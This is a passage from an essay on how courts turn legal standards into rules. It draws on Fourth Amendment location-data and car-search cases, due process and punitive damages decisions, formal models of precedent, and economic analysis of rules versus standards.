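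Harlan's test replaced one standard with another, and the Court spent the next decades working out how it applied. In 1976 the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they have voluntarily given to a bank, and in 1979 it held the same about the numbers they dial on a telephone. These two decisions produced something close to a rule, which lawyers call the *third-party doctrine*. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that the police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. In 2012, though, five justices wrote or joined opinions that treated long-term satellite tracking of a car differently.

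The U.S. Supreme Court made the first large exception to the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a series of robberies and obtained records of the antennas his phone had connected to, which contained 12,898 location points over 127 days. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, although his phone company already had them. It reasoned that a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, and that people have no real choice about carrying one.

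A footnote limited the decision. One of the two phone companies had received an order for just seven days of records, and the Court held only that looking at seven days' worth was a search. It expressly left open whether the police could look at records from a shorter period without triggering the Fourth Amendment. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, complained of an arbitrary six-day cutoff.

The majority had discussed several reasons for its decision without saying which were essential, so lower courts had to work that out. Tokson (2021), in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, summarised a study of all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the decision up to March 2021. In 217 of them the judges gave a definite answer to whether there had been a search:

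| Consideration | Number of the 217 decisions that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | 116 |
| How revealing the data are | 93 |
| Whether disclosure was automatic or voluntary | 61 |

All three correlated with the results, and Tokson described them as the beginnings of a "Carpenter test". Judges seldom discussed how many people a type of surveillance affected, even though the Supreme Court had mentioned it, and several rejected it outright. In one case about a hidden camera near an apartment door, an appeals court found no search partly because the camera had recorded only four short clips in six hours.

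Lower courts were therefore forming a rule, but unevenly. According to *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, the full version of Tokson's study, some courts applied the decision broadly while others tried to narrow it. In 29 of the 217 rulings, judges used a strong version of the third-party doctrine that was hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*. Brownstein (2023) likewise describes a "divergent legal landscape" in cases about live tracking and "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of every phone that connected to an antenna.

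Many courts avoided deciding whether there had been a search. Judges usually exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search, but they may admit it if the police relied in good faith on a warrant, a statute or earlier case law. Tokson found that 144 of 399 decisions that applied *Carpenter* in substance ended on this ground without deciding the search question. Such decisions add nothing to the law of searches, which slows the conversion of the standard into rules.

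### *Chatrie v. United States*

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Video showed him approaching with what looked like a phone at his ear, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. This warrant covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union. At the time, Google kept a record called Location History for hundreds of millions of users, with an entry about every two minutes.

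The police used the warrant in three steps. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. Finally, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the evidence. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the federal appeals court ruled that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily shared only "two hours' worth" of data. When all the judges reheard the case, they divided seven to seven on whether there had been a search and upheld his conviction in a one-sentence opinion.

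On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Google's Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within about 20 metres and show which floor of a building it was on, whereas Carpenter's records had placed him in areas of up to four square miles. She also doubted that users had really chosen to share the data, because Google repeatedly asked them to turn the feature on without explaining how often it would record their location.

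The government mainly argued that two hours was too short to count. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can reveal a great deal, and that the police can pick exactly the hours they want from a record of everything. More generally, she argued that the protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". Opening a front door, for example, is a search even if the police see only a rug.

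In a footnote she listed the problems that a time limit would create. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for the morning's data and then, after skipping half an hour, for the afternoon's? Would state and federal investigators each get six hours? The majority avoided these questions by ruling that any police access to a phone's location records is a search, however short the period. Emergencies can still excuse the lack of a warrant.

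Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there was a search but would abandon the *Katz* test. In his view, nobody knows whether it refers to the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to have, and judges are badly placed to decide either. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should violate a reasonable expectation when two hours of an officer following someone would not. He would instead have asked whether the data were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", which the amendment names. Gorsuch considered the record Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and his agreement with Google called it "your" information.

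In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito accused the majority of removing every limit that had made *Carpenter* narrow. He noted that the data covered a short period, that the circle was centred on a public place and that users had to switch the feature on. He also asked why bank records, which can reveal someone's religion, politics and medical history, should remain unprotected when two hours of location data are protected. Kagan does not really answer that question. Alito also objected that the Court should not have taken the case, because Chatrie would almost certainly lose on good-faith grounds and Google had stopped keeping the data on its own servers in 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that objection, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought it did not protect data about public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

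The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because the police rather than a magistrate had chosen whom to investigate further. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the police can write a valid geofence warrant. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that another federal appeals court considers all such warrants unconstitutional, and that the Supreme Court seems to have left that ruling in place. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, had scheduled argument on the remaining questions.

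The law on other kinds of data is also unsettled. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites a Colorado decision that required a warrant before the police could ask a search engine who had looked up certain words, and a Pennsylvania decision that did not. Lower courts will have to decide how much of the test they had been building still applies. The factor they mentioned most often was the amount of data, which no longer affects whether obtaining phone locations counts as a search but may still matter for a hidden camera.

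### The car of an arrested driver

When the police arrest someone, they may search the area within the person's "immediate control" without a warrant. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Chimel v. California* (1969) because an arrested person might grab a weapon or destroy evidence. Lower courts found the standard hard to apply to cars, because it was unclear whether a driver who had already got out could still reach the back seat.

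*New York v. Belton* (1981) gave the police a simple rule. A state trooper had stopped a speeding car, smelled marijuana and arrested the four men inside. While they stood apart on the roadside, he searched the car and found cocaine in a zipped pocket of Roger Belton's jacket. The Court reasoned that things inside the passenger compartment are generally within reach, even if not always, and that officers need rules they can apply quickly. It therefore allowed them to search the whole compartment, but not the trunk, whenever they lawfully arrested someone who had been in the car. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that even this rule left questions, such as whether it covered a search 30 minutes or three hours after the arrest, and whether it included the space under the floorboards.

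For 28 years the police could search a car even when the driver could not reach it. In 2004 the Court extended the rule to people who had left the car before the police approached them. Justice O'Connor remarked in that case that lower courts had come to treat the search as something the police were entitled to.

Rodney Gant's case showed how far the practice had moved from its original justification. Police in Tucson arrested him for driving with a suspended licence, handcuffed him and locked him in a patrol car. They then searched his car and found cocaine in a jacket on the back seat. When a lawyer later asked an officer why they had searched the car, he answered that the law allowed it.

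In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), the Court ruled for Gant by five votes to four. The police may now search a car on the basis of an arrest only if the arrested person could reach into it at the time of the search, or if it is reasonable to believe the car contains evidence of the crime that led to the arrest. The police could not reasonably expect to find evidence of Gant's offence, driving with a suspended licence, in his car. The majority described this as a narrow reading of *Belton*, but Alito, in dissent, said it effectively overruled *Belton*, which seems the more accurate description of what changed for the police.

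The second condition brought back some judgment, since someone has to decide what is reasonable to believe. *Gant* did little for many people whose cars the police had already searched, because in *Davis v. United States* (2011) the Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from a search that was lawful at the time under the appeals court's reading of *Belton*.

### What hearing is due

Due process cases about hearings developed differently. In the late 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a caseworker's review and a week's notice. The family could object in writing, but it got a hearing only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting. It also specified that recipients must have notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and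 to question hostile witnesses, and the right to bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on evidence from the hearing and state the reasons for it.

That was a detailed set of rules for one kind of benefit, and it was unclear how many other kinds it covered. George Eldridge received disability payments from the federal government, which ended them in 1972 after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He asked for the kind of hearing that welfare recipients got. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused and set out three considerations for deciding what procedure is due:

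1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Roughly, due process requires a safeguard when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake, *d* is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a mistake, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. If a hearing costs $300 and one mistake is prevented for every 50 hearings, the hearings are worthwhile if each mistake would cost the person more than $15,000. Judges hardly ever do this arithmetic, because they rarely know *d* and cannot put a dollar value on much of the loss.

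The Court thought that Eldridge had less to lose than a welfare recipient, because disability payments did not depend on poverty, and that medical reports were more reliable than a caseworker's impressions. Brennan replied in dissent that the bank had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and creditors had taken the furniture, so the whole family had to sleep in one bed. The majority judged the loss by what usually happens to recipients, not by what had happened to Eldridge. This helps turn the balancing test into a rule, because a court that weighs a typical recipient's interests has in effect decided the next recipient's case too.

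The three considerations are still a standard, but the Court has now applied them firmly enough that lower courts can follow its decisions without much weighing of their own. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), it held that a public employee who can be dismissed only for cause must be told the charges and the evidence, and have a chance to respond, before being dismissed. A judge deciding another such employee's case can start from those requirements. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), a man had paid $134.50 to recover his towed car and got a hearing 27 days after the tow. The Court found no violation, since he had the car back and was only waiting for a possible refund. Ames, the taxi driver in Marlow, would have had a much better argument.

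In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Court decided whether owners of cars that police had seized in drug cases must get an early hearing to seek their cars' return while they waited for the main hearing. The majority did not weigh the three considerations. It held that two decisions from the 1980s had settled the matter and that a timely main hearing was enough. Justice Sotomayor dissented and would have used the *Mathews* balance.

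### How much punishment is too much

*Punitive damages* are money a jury awards to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the harm. The Supreme Court has held that a "grossly excessive" award violates due process. In 1991 it upheld an award of about four times the compensation and said this might be close to the limit, but it refused to set a numerical one.

The Supreme Court first struck down a punitive award as grossly excessive in *BMW v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, paid about $40,000 for a new BMW and later discovered that the company had repainted it before the sale without telling him. A jury gave him $4,000 for the loss in value and $4 million in punitive damages, and Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million. The Supreme Court found even that amount too high. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of the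 punitive award to the harm, and the fines the law provides for similar misconduct, but it again declined to name a maximum ratio. Scalia wrote in dissent that these guideposts "mark a road to nowhere".

Seven years later the Court came much closer to setting a number. The insurer State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell after a fatal road accident, although its own investigators thought he was at fault. When a jury found him liable for far more than his policy covered, the company's lawyer suggested that he and his wife sell their house. The Campbells sued State Farm and eventually won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and wrote that few awards above a "single-digit ratio" of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. It added that where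 the compensation is large, the limit might be one to one.

Utah's highest court then reduced the award to just over $9 million, nine times the compensation. It evidently treated the phrase as a ceiling and set the award at that limit. Other courts have continued to treat the test more as a standard. In the same year as *Campbell*, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of about 37 times the compensation for hotel guests whom the hotel had knowingly put in rooms with bedbugs. Their compensation was only $5,000 each, and the Supreme Court had left room for higher ratios where bad conduct causes a small financial loss.

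### Why only some of the words became numbers

| Words of the standard | Where the cases have arrived | What judges still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Promptly" after arrest (United States) | 48 hours | Whether a shorter delay was unreasonable or an emergency excuses a longer one |
| "Promptly" before a judge (Strasbourg) | Four days | Whether the authorities could have acted sooner |
| "Reasonable expectation of privacy" in a phone's location | Any police access is a search | Whether the warrant was valid |
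| Area within an arrested person's "immediate control" | Two conditions for searching a car | Whether it was reasonable to expect evidence |
| "Due process" before a loss | A balance, with fixed requirements for some familiar situations | Almost everything in a new situation |
| "Grossly excessive" punitive damages | Usually less than ten times the compensation | How bad the conduct was |

A court can reach a number only if what it is judging comes in units, such as hours in jail or dollars of damages. The fairness of a hearing depends on several things that nobody can add up. Location data also come in hours, but the Court refused to count them in *Chatrie*, most likely because it could set the limit at zero there and could not in *McLaughlin*. The police can apply for a warrant before they look at any data, as they did in Virginia. A judge cannot review every arrest at the moment it happens,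 so if the Court wanted a firm limit on the wait, that limit had to be above zero.

The three considerations in *Mathews* also have to work for situations as different as welfare, public jobs and towed cars, and no single requirement would suit them all. The Court has therefore kept the general formula and let firmer rules develop for each kind of loss. In *Barnes*, by contrast, it rejected the firmer rule that lower courts had developed for police force.

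People who must act quickly also need clearer instructions than judges do. That was the main argument for *Belton*, and it has some force, since a trooper with four suspects cannot conduct a balancing test. But it is an argument for having a rule, and it gives little help in choosing one. Police can follow *Gant* at the roadside nearly as easily as *Belton*, because officers know whether they have locked the driver in a patrol car.

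Numbers are the hardest results to justify from the words of a constitution. Nothing about punishment changes when punitive damages rise from nine times the compensation to ten. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in *Campbell* that such figures would be unremarkable in a statute but did not belong in a federal court's ruling on what due process requires. Probably for this reason, the figures in *McLaughlin* and *Campbell* are less strict than they first appear, and both leave room to argue that a particular case is exceptional.

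A number can also enter the case law without anyone having chosen it as a rule. The seven days in *Carpenter* began as the amount of data the police had requested, and the four days and six hours in *Brogan* as the time they had held someone. Strasbourg's judges made theirs a maximum. In *Chatrie*, Alito treated the seven days as a constitutional line that the majority was abandoning, while Kagan read the earlier decision as leaving shorter periods undecided. The NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, now advises its members that short-term tracking gets no "grace-period".

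## What does a past decision commit a later decider to?

Alito and Kagan both had the full opinion in *Carpenter* and knew who had won, but they disagreed about what it had settled. Legal theorists have three main accounts of how a past decision binds later deciders. Over the past two decades, philosophers and computer scientists have made parts of these accounts exact enough for a computer program to apply.

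### A rule, a rule with exceptions, or a ranking

The accounts lead to different results for another vehicle in Marlow. Suppose that in Ames's case the police blamed a staff shortage for the nine-day wait, and Ames ignored a letter from them. The police now impound a van belonging to Ellis, a florist. She also waits nine days for a hearing, but she had asked the police to postpone it so that she could find a lawyer.

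Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two American legal theorists, think a precedent lays down a rule that judges must apply to every case its words cover until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Like Ames, Ellis needs her vehicle for work and waited nine days, so on this view she wins, even if the judges find that result silly. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, reports an argument for this strictness. If judges followed a rule only when they thought it worth preserving, and everybody knew this, nobody could rely on the rule and there would be little left to preserve. Rigoni mainly objects that such theories ignore distinguishing, an ordinary part of common-law judging.

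Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that later courts may change the rule only by narrowing it, and that the narrowed rule must still produce the original result in the earlier case and in any other case that relied on it. Marlow's court could therefore add "unless the owner asked for the delay" and rule against Ellis. It could not add "unless the owner ignored a letter from the police", because Ames also ignored one and would lose under that rule.

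Alexander and Sherwin answer that these limits are an illusion, because a judge can always reword a forbidden change so that it passes. For example, she could write "unless the owner ignored a letter from the police and does not drive a taxi". Ames still wins under that rule, and every florist who ignored a letter loses.

In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argued that they do not. A court weighs the reasons on each side of the case before it, and later courts must proceed as if it weighed them correctly. Ames's court decided that the loss of a livelihood outweighed a shortage of staff. It did not consider a delay that the owner had requested, so the court in Ellis's case may decide either way. A judge who relied on the taxi to distinguish the cases would have to explain why not driving one is a reason to let the police take longer.

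### Horty's two models

The philosopher John Horty turned the idea of weighing reasons into a formal theory in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) and related articles. The theory describes a case by its *factors*, recurring patterns of facts that each favour one side and are either present or absent. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a test of language models, describes cases the same way.

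Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, restate Horty's definitions compactly. In words, they are:

- A *case* consists of the factors present, the winner and the *reason*. The reason is a set of factors on the winner's side that the court considered enough to support the result.
- A *case base* is a set of decided cases.
- Each case creates a *priority* between reasons. If a court ruled for one side because of reason *R*, then *R*, alone or with more factors for that side, outranks every combination of the loser's factors in that case.
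- A case base is *inconsistent* if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first.
- A consistent case base *forces* an outcome in a new case if a decision for the other side would make it inconsistent. If either decision would keep it consistent, the court is free.

In the *reason model*, *R* is whatever the court gave as its reason. In the *result model*, *R* includes all the factors that favoured the winner, whatever the court wrote. A later court must then follow the precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains every factor that favoured the winner and no factor for the loser that was absent from the earlier case.

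Under these definitions, two cases with different winners contradict each other exactly when each contains the reason for the other's outcome. When this happens, both courts had the same two reasons before them and ranked them in opposite orders.

### Eight searches

A small example of a warrantless police search shows how the models differ. One factor, a resident's consent (*s1*), favours the state. Three factors favour the person challenging the evidence: the police searched a home (*p1*), they searched at night (*p2*), and another resident was present and objected (*p3*).

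In Case 1, the police search a home at night. A resident consents and nobody objects, and the court rules for the state because of the consent. In Case 2, the police search a home during the day. One resident consents, but another is present and objects, and the court rules against the state because of the objection.

The court in Case 1 ranked consent above home, above night and above the two together. Nobody objected in that case, so it did not rank consent against an objection, and the court in Case 2 could have ruled for either side. By ruling for the person, the second court ranked the objection above the consent. The two decisions are consistent because the objection that decided Case 2 was absent from Case 1.

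A precedent can leave the result of a later case open and still rule out some ways of justifying it. The court in Case 2 could not have ruled for the person on the ground that the police searched a home. That would have ranked home above consent, and the court in Case 1 had already ranked consent above home.

When a resident has consented, the other three factors can combine in eight ways:

| Factors present besides consent | Result model | Reason model |
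|---|---|---|
| None | State | State |
| Home | State | State |
| Night | State | State |
| Home, night (Case 1) | State | State |
| Objection | Open | Person |
| Home, objection (Case 2) | Person | Person |
| Night, objection | Open | Person |
| Home, night, objection | Person | Person |

Case 1 settles the four searches without an objection under both models, because consent was the only factor on the state's side and so the stated reason included everything the state had. The models differ on Case 2. Under the result model, the reason is the home and the objection together, so Case 2 binds a later court only if the police searched a home. If two people share a car and one objects to a search of it, the court is free to decide either way. Under the reason model, the objection is enough by itself, so Case 2 settles all four searches with an objection.

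Under the reason model, two decisions have produced a complete rule that consent suffices unless a present co-resident objects. Raz's account gives the same rule, because Case 1 establishes that consent suffices and Case 2 narrows that rule without changing the result in Case 1. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that two apparently different models of this kind are equivalent. He prefers to describe courts as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, rather than writing and amending rules.

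The facts and the winners are the same in both columns of the table. The reason model settles the last two searches because the court relied on the objection alone. If the court had written "because she objected to the search of her home", the model would have settled only six searches too.

The effect grows quickly with the number of factors. If ten factors could favour the person, they could combine with consent in 1,024 ways. A ruling for the person that relied on one factor would settle 512 of those combinations. Each factor the court added to its reason would halve that number, so a reason with five factors would settle 32. This is why a judge who lets Suzie Q ride only because she is a teenager turns the standard into a rule much faster than a judge who relies on a combination of details.

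All of this assumes that a reader can tell what the reason was. Stevens points out that after *Dillon v. Legg* nobody could say whether the court's considerations were necessary or sufficient, or whether being close to the accident could make up for a distant relationship. The reason model can't be applied to an opinion like that until somebody picks a definite set of factors. A cautious court could assume that every factor on the winning side was necessary, as the result model does. Lower courts had a similar problem with *Carpenter*.

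### *Georgia v. Randolph*

The US Supreme Court decided a real version of Case 2 in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006). In July 2001, Janet Randolph told police in Americus, Georgia, that her husband Scott used cocaine and that there was evidence in their house. Scott refused to let a sergeant search it. The sergeant then asked Janet, who agreed and led him to a bedroom, where he noticed a piece of drinking straw with powder on it. The trial judge admitted the evidence because Janet shared authority over the house. Two higher courts in Georgia disagreed.

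*United States v. Matlock* (1974) was the precedent that most resembled Case 1. A woman had let the police into the house she shared with Matlock while he sat in a squad car nearby. The Court held that her consent was valid against the "absent, nonconsenting person" who lived with her. Because of the word "absent", even a judge who shared Alexander and Sherwin's view could have ruled for Scott Randolph, who was present.

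The Court ruled for him by five votes to three. Justice David Souter argued from ordinary manners that no sensible visitor would enter at one resident's invitation while another stood in the doorway saying "stay out". Nothing in law or custom ranks one resident above the other. If a resident is present and refuses, the search is therefore unreasonable as to that resident, even if someone else consents.

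That sounds like the rule in the table, but Souter also relied on respect for the privacy of the home. A judge considering an objection to the search of a shared car could reasonably treat the home as part of the reason, and would then be free to rule either way, as in the result model. So a clear holding can leave room to argue about how broad its reason was.

The Court also wanted to preserve *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), in which the man who might have objected was asleep in the apartment. It admitted that this required a "fine line". A resident who objects at the door will win, while one who is nearby but takes no part in the conversation will lose. Souter accepted that this was formalistic but defended it because both halves of the rule are simple. He made an exception for when the police remove somebody from the entrance to avoid an objection.

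Souter added that the decision did not affect the power of the police to enter and protect a resident from domestic violence. In the model, danger to a resident is a new factor for the state (*s2*), and it creates eight more combinations. The state wins the four without an objection, because its position is stronger than in Case 1. The four with an objection are open, because Case 2 ranked an objection above consent alone, not above consent and danger together. The rule that emerged from the two cases therefore needs another clause as soon as a court recognises another factor.

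### Amounts, courts and conflicts

The simple models cannot represent amounts. They record nine days and four days alike as a wait, and they cannot show that Matlock, in the squad car, was closer to the door than a resident who is abroad. *The Binding Force of Law*, an economics working paper by Sigstad and Spamann, uses quantities instead. Each possible rule multiplies the quantities by weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The law at any moment is the set of all such rules that agree with past decisions, and each new decision removes some of them.

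Suppose only the length of the wait mattered in Marlow, and the courts had held that four days is prompt and nine is not. The limit would be somewhere between four and nine days. A decision about a wait of six and a half days would cut that range in half, whoever won. If an owner won after waiting eight and a half days, the decision would remove only a tenth of it. With a second quantity that mattered, such as the owner's daily losses, each decision would settle less. If Ames lost $200 a day for nine days, his case does not determine whether an owner would win after losing $300 a day for seven.

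Sigstad and Spamann prove that the set of open cases never grows unless a court overrules an earlier decision, and that the number of decisions needed to settle a question rises in proportion to the number of quantities it involves. They also show how judges can obey the law in every case and still move it a long way. When a case is open, judges choose the result they prefer, which limits the choices of later judges, so where the law ends up depends heavily on the order in which cases arrive. Their basic model includes only the facts and outcome of each decision. Because it leaves out the effect of broadly worded reasons, it probably understates how quickly a court can settle the law.

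Horty's models also treat all courts alike and assume that past decisions are consistent, which real ones often aren't. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example about a company that accuses a competitor of taking a trade secret:

| | For the company | For the competitor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Took security measures | Product could be reverse-engineered; company told outsiders | Company |
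| Case 2 | Took security measures; competitor deceived it | Product could be reverse-engineered | Competitor |
| Case 3 | Took security measures; competitor deceived it | Product could be reverse-engineered; company told outsiders | ? |

The company won Case 1 but lost Case 2, even though it had a stronger case in Case 2. Case 3 is at least as strong for the company as Case 1, so the company should win, but it is also at least as strong for the competitor as Case 2, so the competitor should win. The facts alone cannot determine who should win Case 3.

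Courts resolve it by looking at who made each decision and when. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), turns that practice into a procedure modelled on the courts of England and Wales:

1. Ignore decisions by courts that have no authority over the present one.
2. Ignore decisions that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
3. Ignore decisions that a court made in ignorance of a binding precedent. English lawyers call these *per incuriam*.
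4. If the remaining decisions conflict, follow the most recent one from the highest court.

If the Court of Appeal had decided Case 1 and the Supreme Court had decided Case 2, the competitor would win Case 3. The procedure can still end in a tie, for instance if one court issues two conflicting decisions on the same day. Di Florio and colleagues let decisions from the same day or week count as simultaneous, because a judge cannot follow reasons that are not yet published.

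They also mention earlier work that binds lower courts more tightly than a court binds itself. Under its "strict" model, a lower court must follow a precedent whenever the stated reason is present, even if there is something new on the other side. A trial judge in Marlow would then have to rule for Ellis, and only the supreme court could decide that her request for a delay made a difference. This is close to Alexander and Sherwin's account, but it applies only to lower courts. It would make trial courts more predictable, but it would also produce some bad results that only an appeal could correct.

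### Who decides which facts count?

These models apply only after someone has described the case, and a critic can say that most of the judging has already been done by then. Alexander and Sherwin argue that any two cases differ in some way, so a judge who dislikes a precedent can pick a difference and present it as a reason not to follow the precedent.

CATO, a well-known computer model of trade secret disputes, uses 26 factors, which can combine in more than 67 million ways. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) acknowledges that with so many combinations, the result model makes it "all too easy" to escape a precedent by pointing to a factor that doesn't match, and that the reason model helps only to some extent. It recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. Whether a company protected its secret when dealing with outsiders, for example, depends on two factors, which can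 combine in only four ways. Fewer than 150 suitable precedents could settle every issue in the model, and an earlier program had already used more than 180 cases.

Splitting cases into issues reduces the number of combinations, but somebody must still decide whether each factor is present. Even deciding whether "a resident consented" takes a good deal of judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Randolph* that a landlord cannot consent for a tenant, nor a hotel manager for a guest. A child of eight might be able to let the police through the front door but could not let them search the parents' bedroom. But the police may rely on the consent of somebody who reasonably appears to live there and does not.

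The Court returned to *Georgia v. Randolph* in *Fernandez v. California* (2014) and held that if the police remove an objecting resident for an objectively reasonable purpose, such as a lawful arrest, the remaining resident may consent to a search. If the factor in *Randolph* was that a resident had objected, the defendant in *Fernandez* should have won. If it was that a resident was present and objecting when the other consented, the state could win. Both descriptions fit *Randolph*, so the Court could not have chosen between them by testing for consistency with that case.

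Rigoni replies that strict rules have the same weakness, because a dishonest judge can twist a rule's words as easily as invent a distinction. He thinks the reasons account does limit honest judges, because a new fact helps a side only if the judge takes it to be a reason for that side, and judges have to identify the reasons before they weigh them. He recognises the worry that judges who dislike a precedent will come to see whatever is different about the new case as a reason. He also cites psychological work suggesting that people often justify their intuitions afterwards.

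Part of an answer is in the models, where a judge who distinguishes a case takes on a new commitment. If Marlow's court rules against Ellis because she asked for the delay, the next owner who asks for one will also lose, unless that owner has something extra in their favour. So the critics seem right that the models move discretion to the description of the facts, but wrong if they conclude that precedent constrains nobody. The constraint grows as cases accumulate, as long as later judges describe the same facts in the same way.

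### What a computer can check

A computer can check whether decisions are consistent once someone has recorded their factors, reasons and outcomes. Liu and colleagues proved this by comparing a case base with a *classifier*, a function that assigns an outcome, or "undecided", to every possible combination of factors. A case base is consistent exactly when some classifier agrees with all its decisions and never changes a result because the winner's position becomes stronger. A program can test this by looking for pairs of opposite decisions that contain each other's reasons. Checking a new decision against a million earlier ones would take at most a million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

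The same program can list which outcomes the precedents force and which they leave open. If a proposed decision contradicts a precedent, the program can identify which one. The losing side could then argue about a particular earlier case instead of making a general complaint about unfairness.

A body of decisions can be consistent without being fair. For example, a court that ruled for the state whenever a resident consented, no matter who objected, would never contradict itself.

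The program also cannot check whether the recorded factors are true. If the sergeant in Georgia had left Scott Randolph's refusal out of his report, the record would have shown a home and a resident's consent but no objection. The program would have reported that the state must win and that this result agreed with every precedent. The same would have happened if the sergeant had reported the refusal but the list of factors had no entry for objections.

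Language models may help to find factors in a written account. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) could read all 26 trade secret factors from the internal states of three models, though only in short generated passages where a simple word-based classifier did about as well. But neither a person nor a model can find an objection that nobody wrote down. Scott Randolph's refusal was clear from the record, so the courts could focus on what it meant. A person whose refusal is missing from the police report has to get it into the record before any precedent about refusals can help.

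## Do the rules that emerge from cases improve over time?

Courts can follow precedent perfectly and still end up with a bad rule. Economists and political scientists have modeled whether case law tends to correct itself, and a few researchers have compared such ideas with large sets of real decisions. It helps to know when a rule is worth having before asking whether it gets better.

### When a rule is worth its cost

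Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two forms by what they cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Suppose Marlow would spend 1,000 to settle exactly how long the police may hold a car before a hearing, and each later dispute would then cost 2. A law that merely promises a "prompt" hearing would cost 100 to write and 10 per dispute. After *n* disputes, the totals are:

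- Rule: 1,000 + 2*n*
- Standard: 100 + 10*n*

The rule costs 900 more at the start but saves 8 per dispute, so it is cheaper overall from the 113th dispute onwards. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, and an AI enforcer might reach its 113th case within a day.

The calculation changes a little for a court that already has a standard. The court has spent the 100 and a rule still costs 1,000, so converting the standard is worthwhile only if the court expects more than 125 further disputes. But a court that has decided fifty cases can better estimate how many more will come and what they will look like.

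These figures leave out the cost of mistakes. If the rule produced the wrong result in 5 percent of disputes and the standard in 3 percent, and each wrong result cost somebody 500, the rule's extra mistakes would cost 10 per dispute. That is more than the 8 it saves, so the rule would not be worthwhile however many disputes arose.

The figures also leave out people who never go to court. Kaplow emphasised that people are more likely to follow a rule they can look up than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. If a seven-day limit leads the police to schedule hearings on the sixth day, the limit prevents disputes that the calculation would otherwise have included.

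### Biased judges and an unleashed dog

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, proposed in 1973 that judge-made law tends towards *efficiency*. For accidents, this means keeping the combined cost of injuries and precautions as low as possible. His argument relied largely on judges trying to reach efficient results. Some economists suggested instead that inefficient rules lead to more lawsuits than efficient ones, so courts get more chances to replace them.

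Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, asked whether the law could improve even if judges favoured one side. In their example, an unleashed dog bites a man. Two facts matter, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is. A leash is worth the trouble if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The law then develops in two steps:

1. The first judge hears a case in which only the dog's temper is at issue, and sets a limit on that. If the limit is 0.5, owners of more aggressive dogs must pay for bites and other owners need not. This gets some cases wrong, such as a fairly gentle dog on a packed playground.
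2. A later judge hears a case in which the crowd matters. That judge has to accept the limit of 0.5 but can distinguish the precedent by adding a crowding limit for gentle dogs and another for aggressive ones.

If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, an unbiased second judge would set the crowding limits at 0.75 for gentle dogs and 0.25 for aggressive ones. A judge who favours owners might choose 0.9 and 0.4. Their formulas give these shares of all possible situations in which the law gets the answer wrong:

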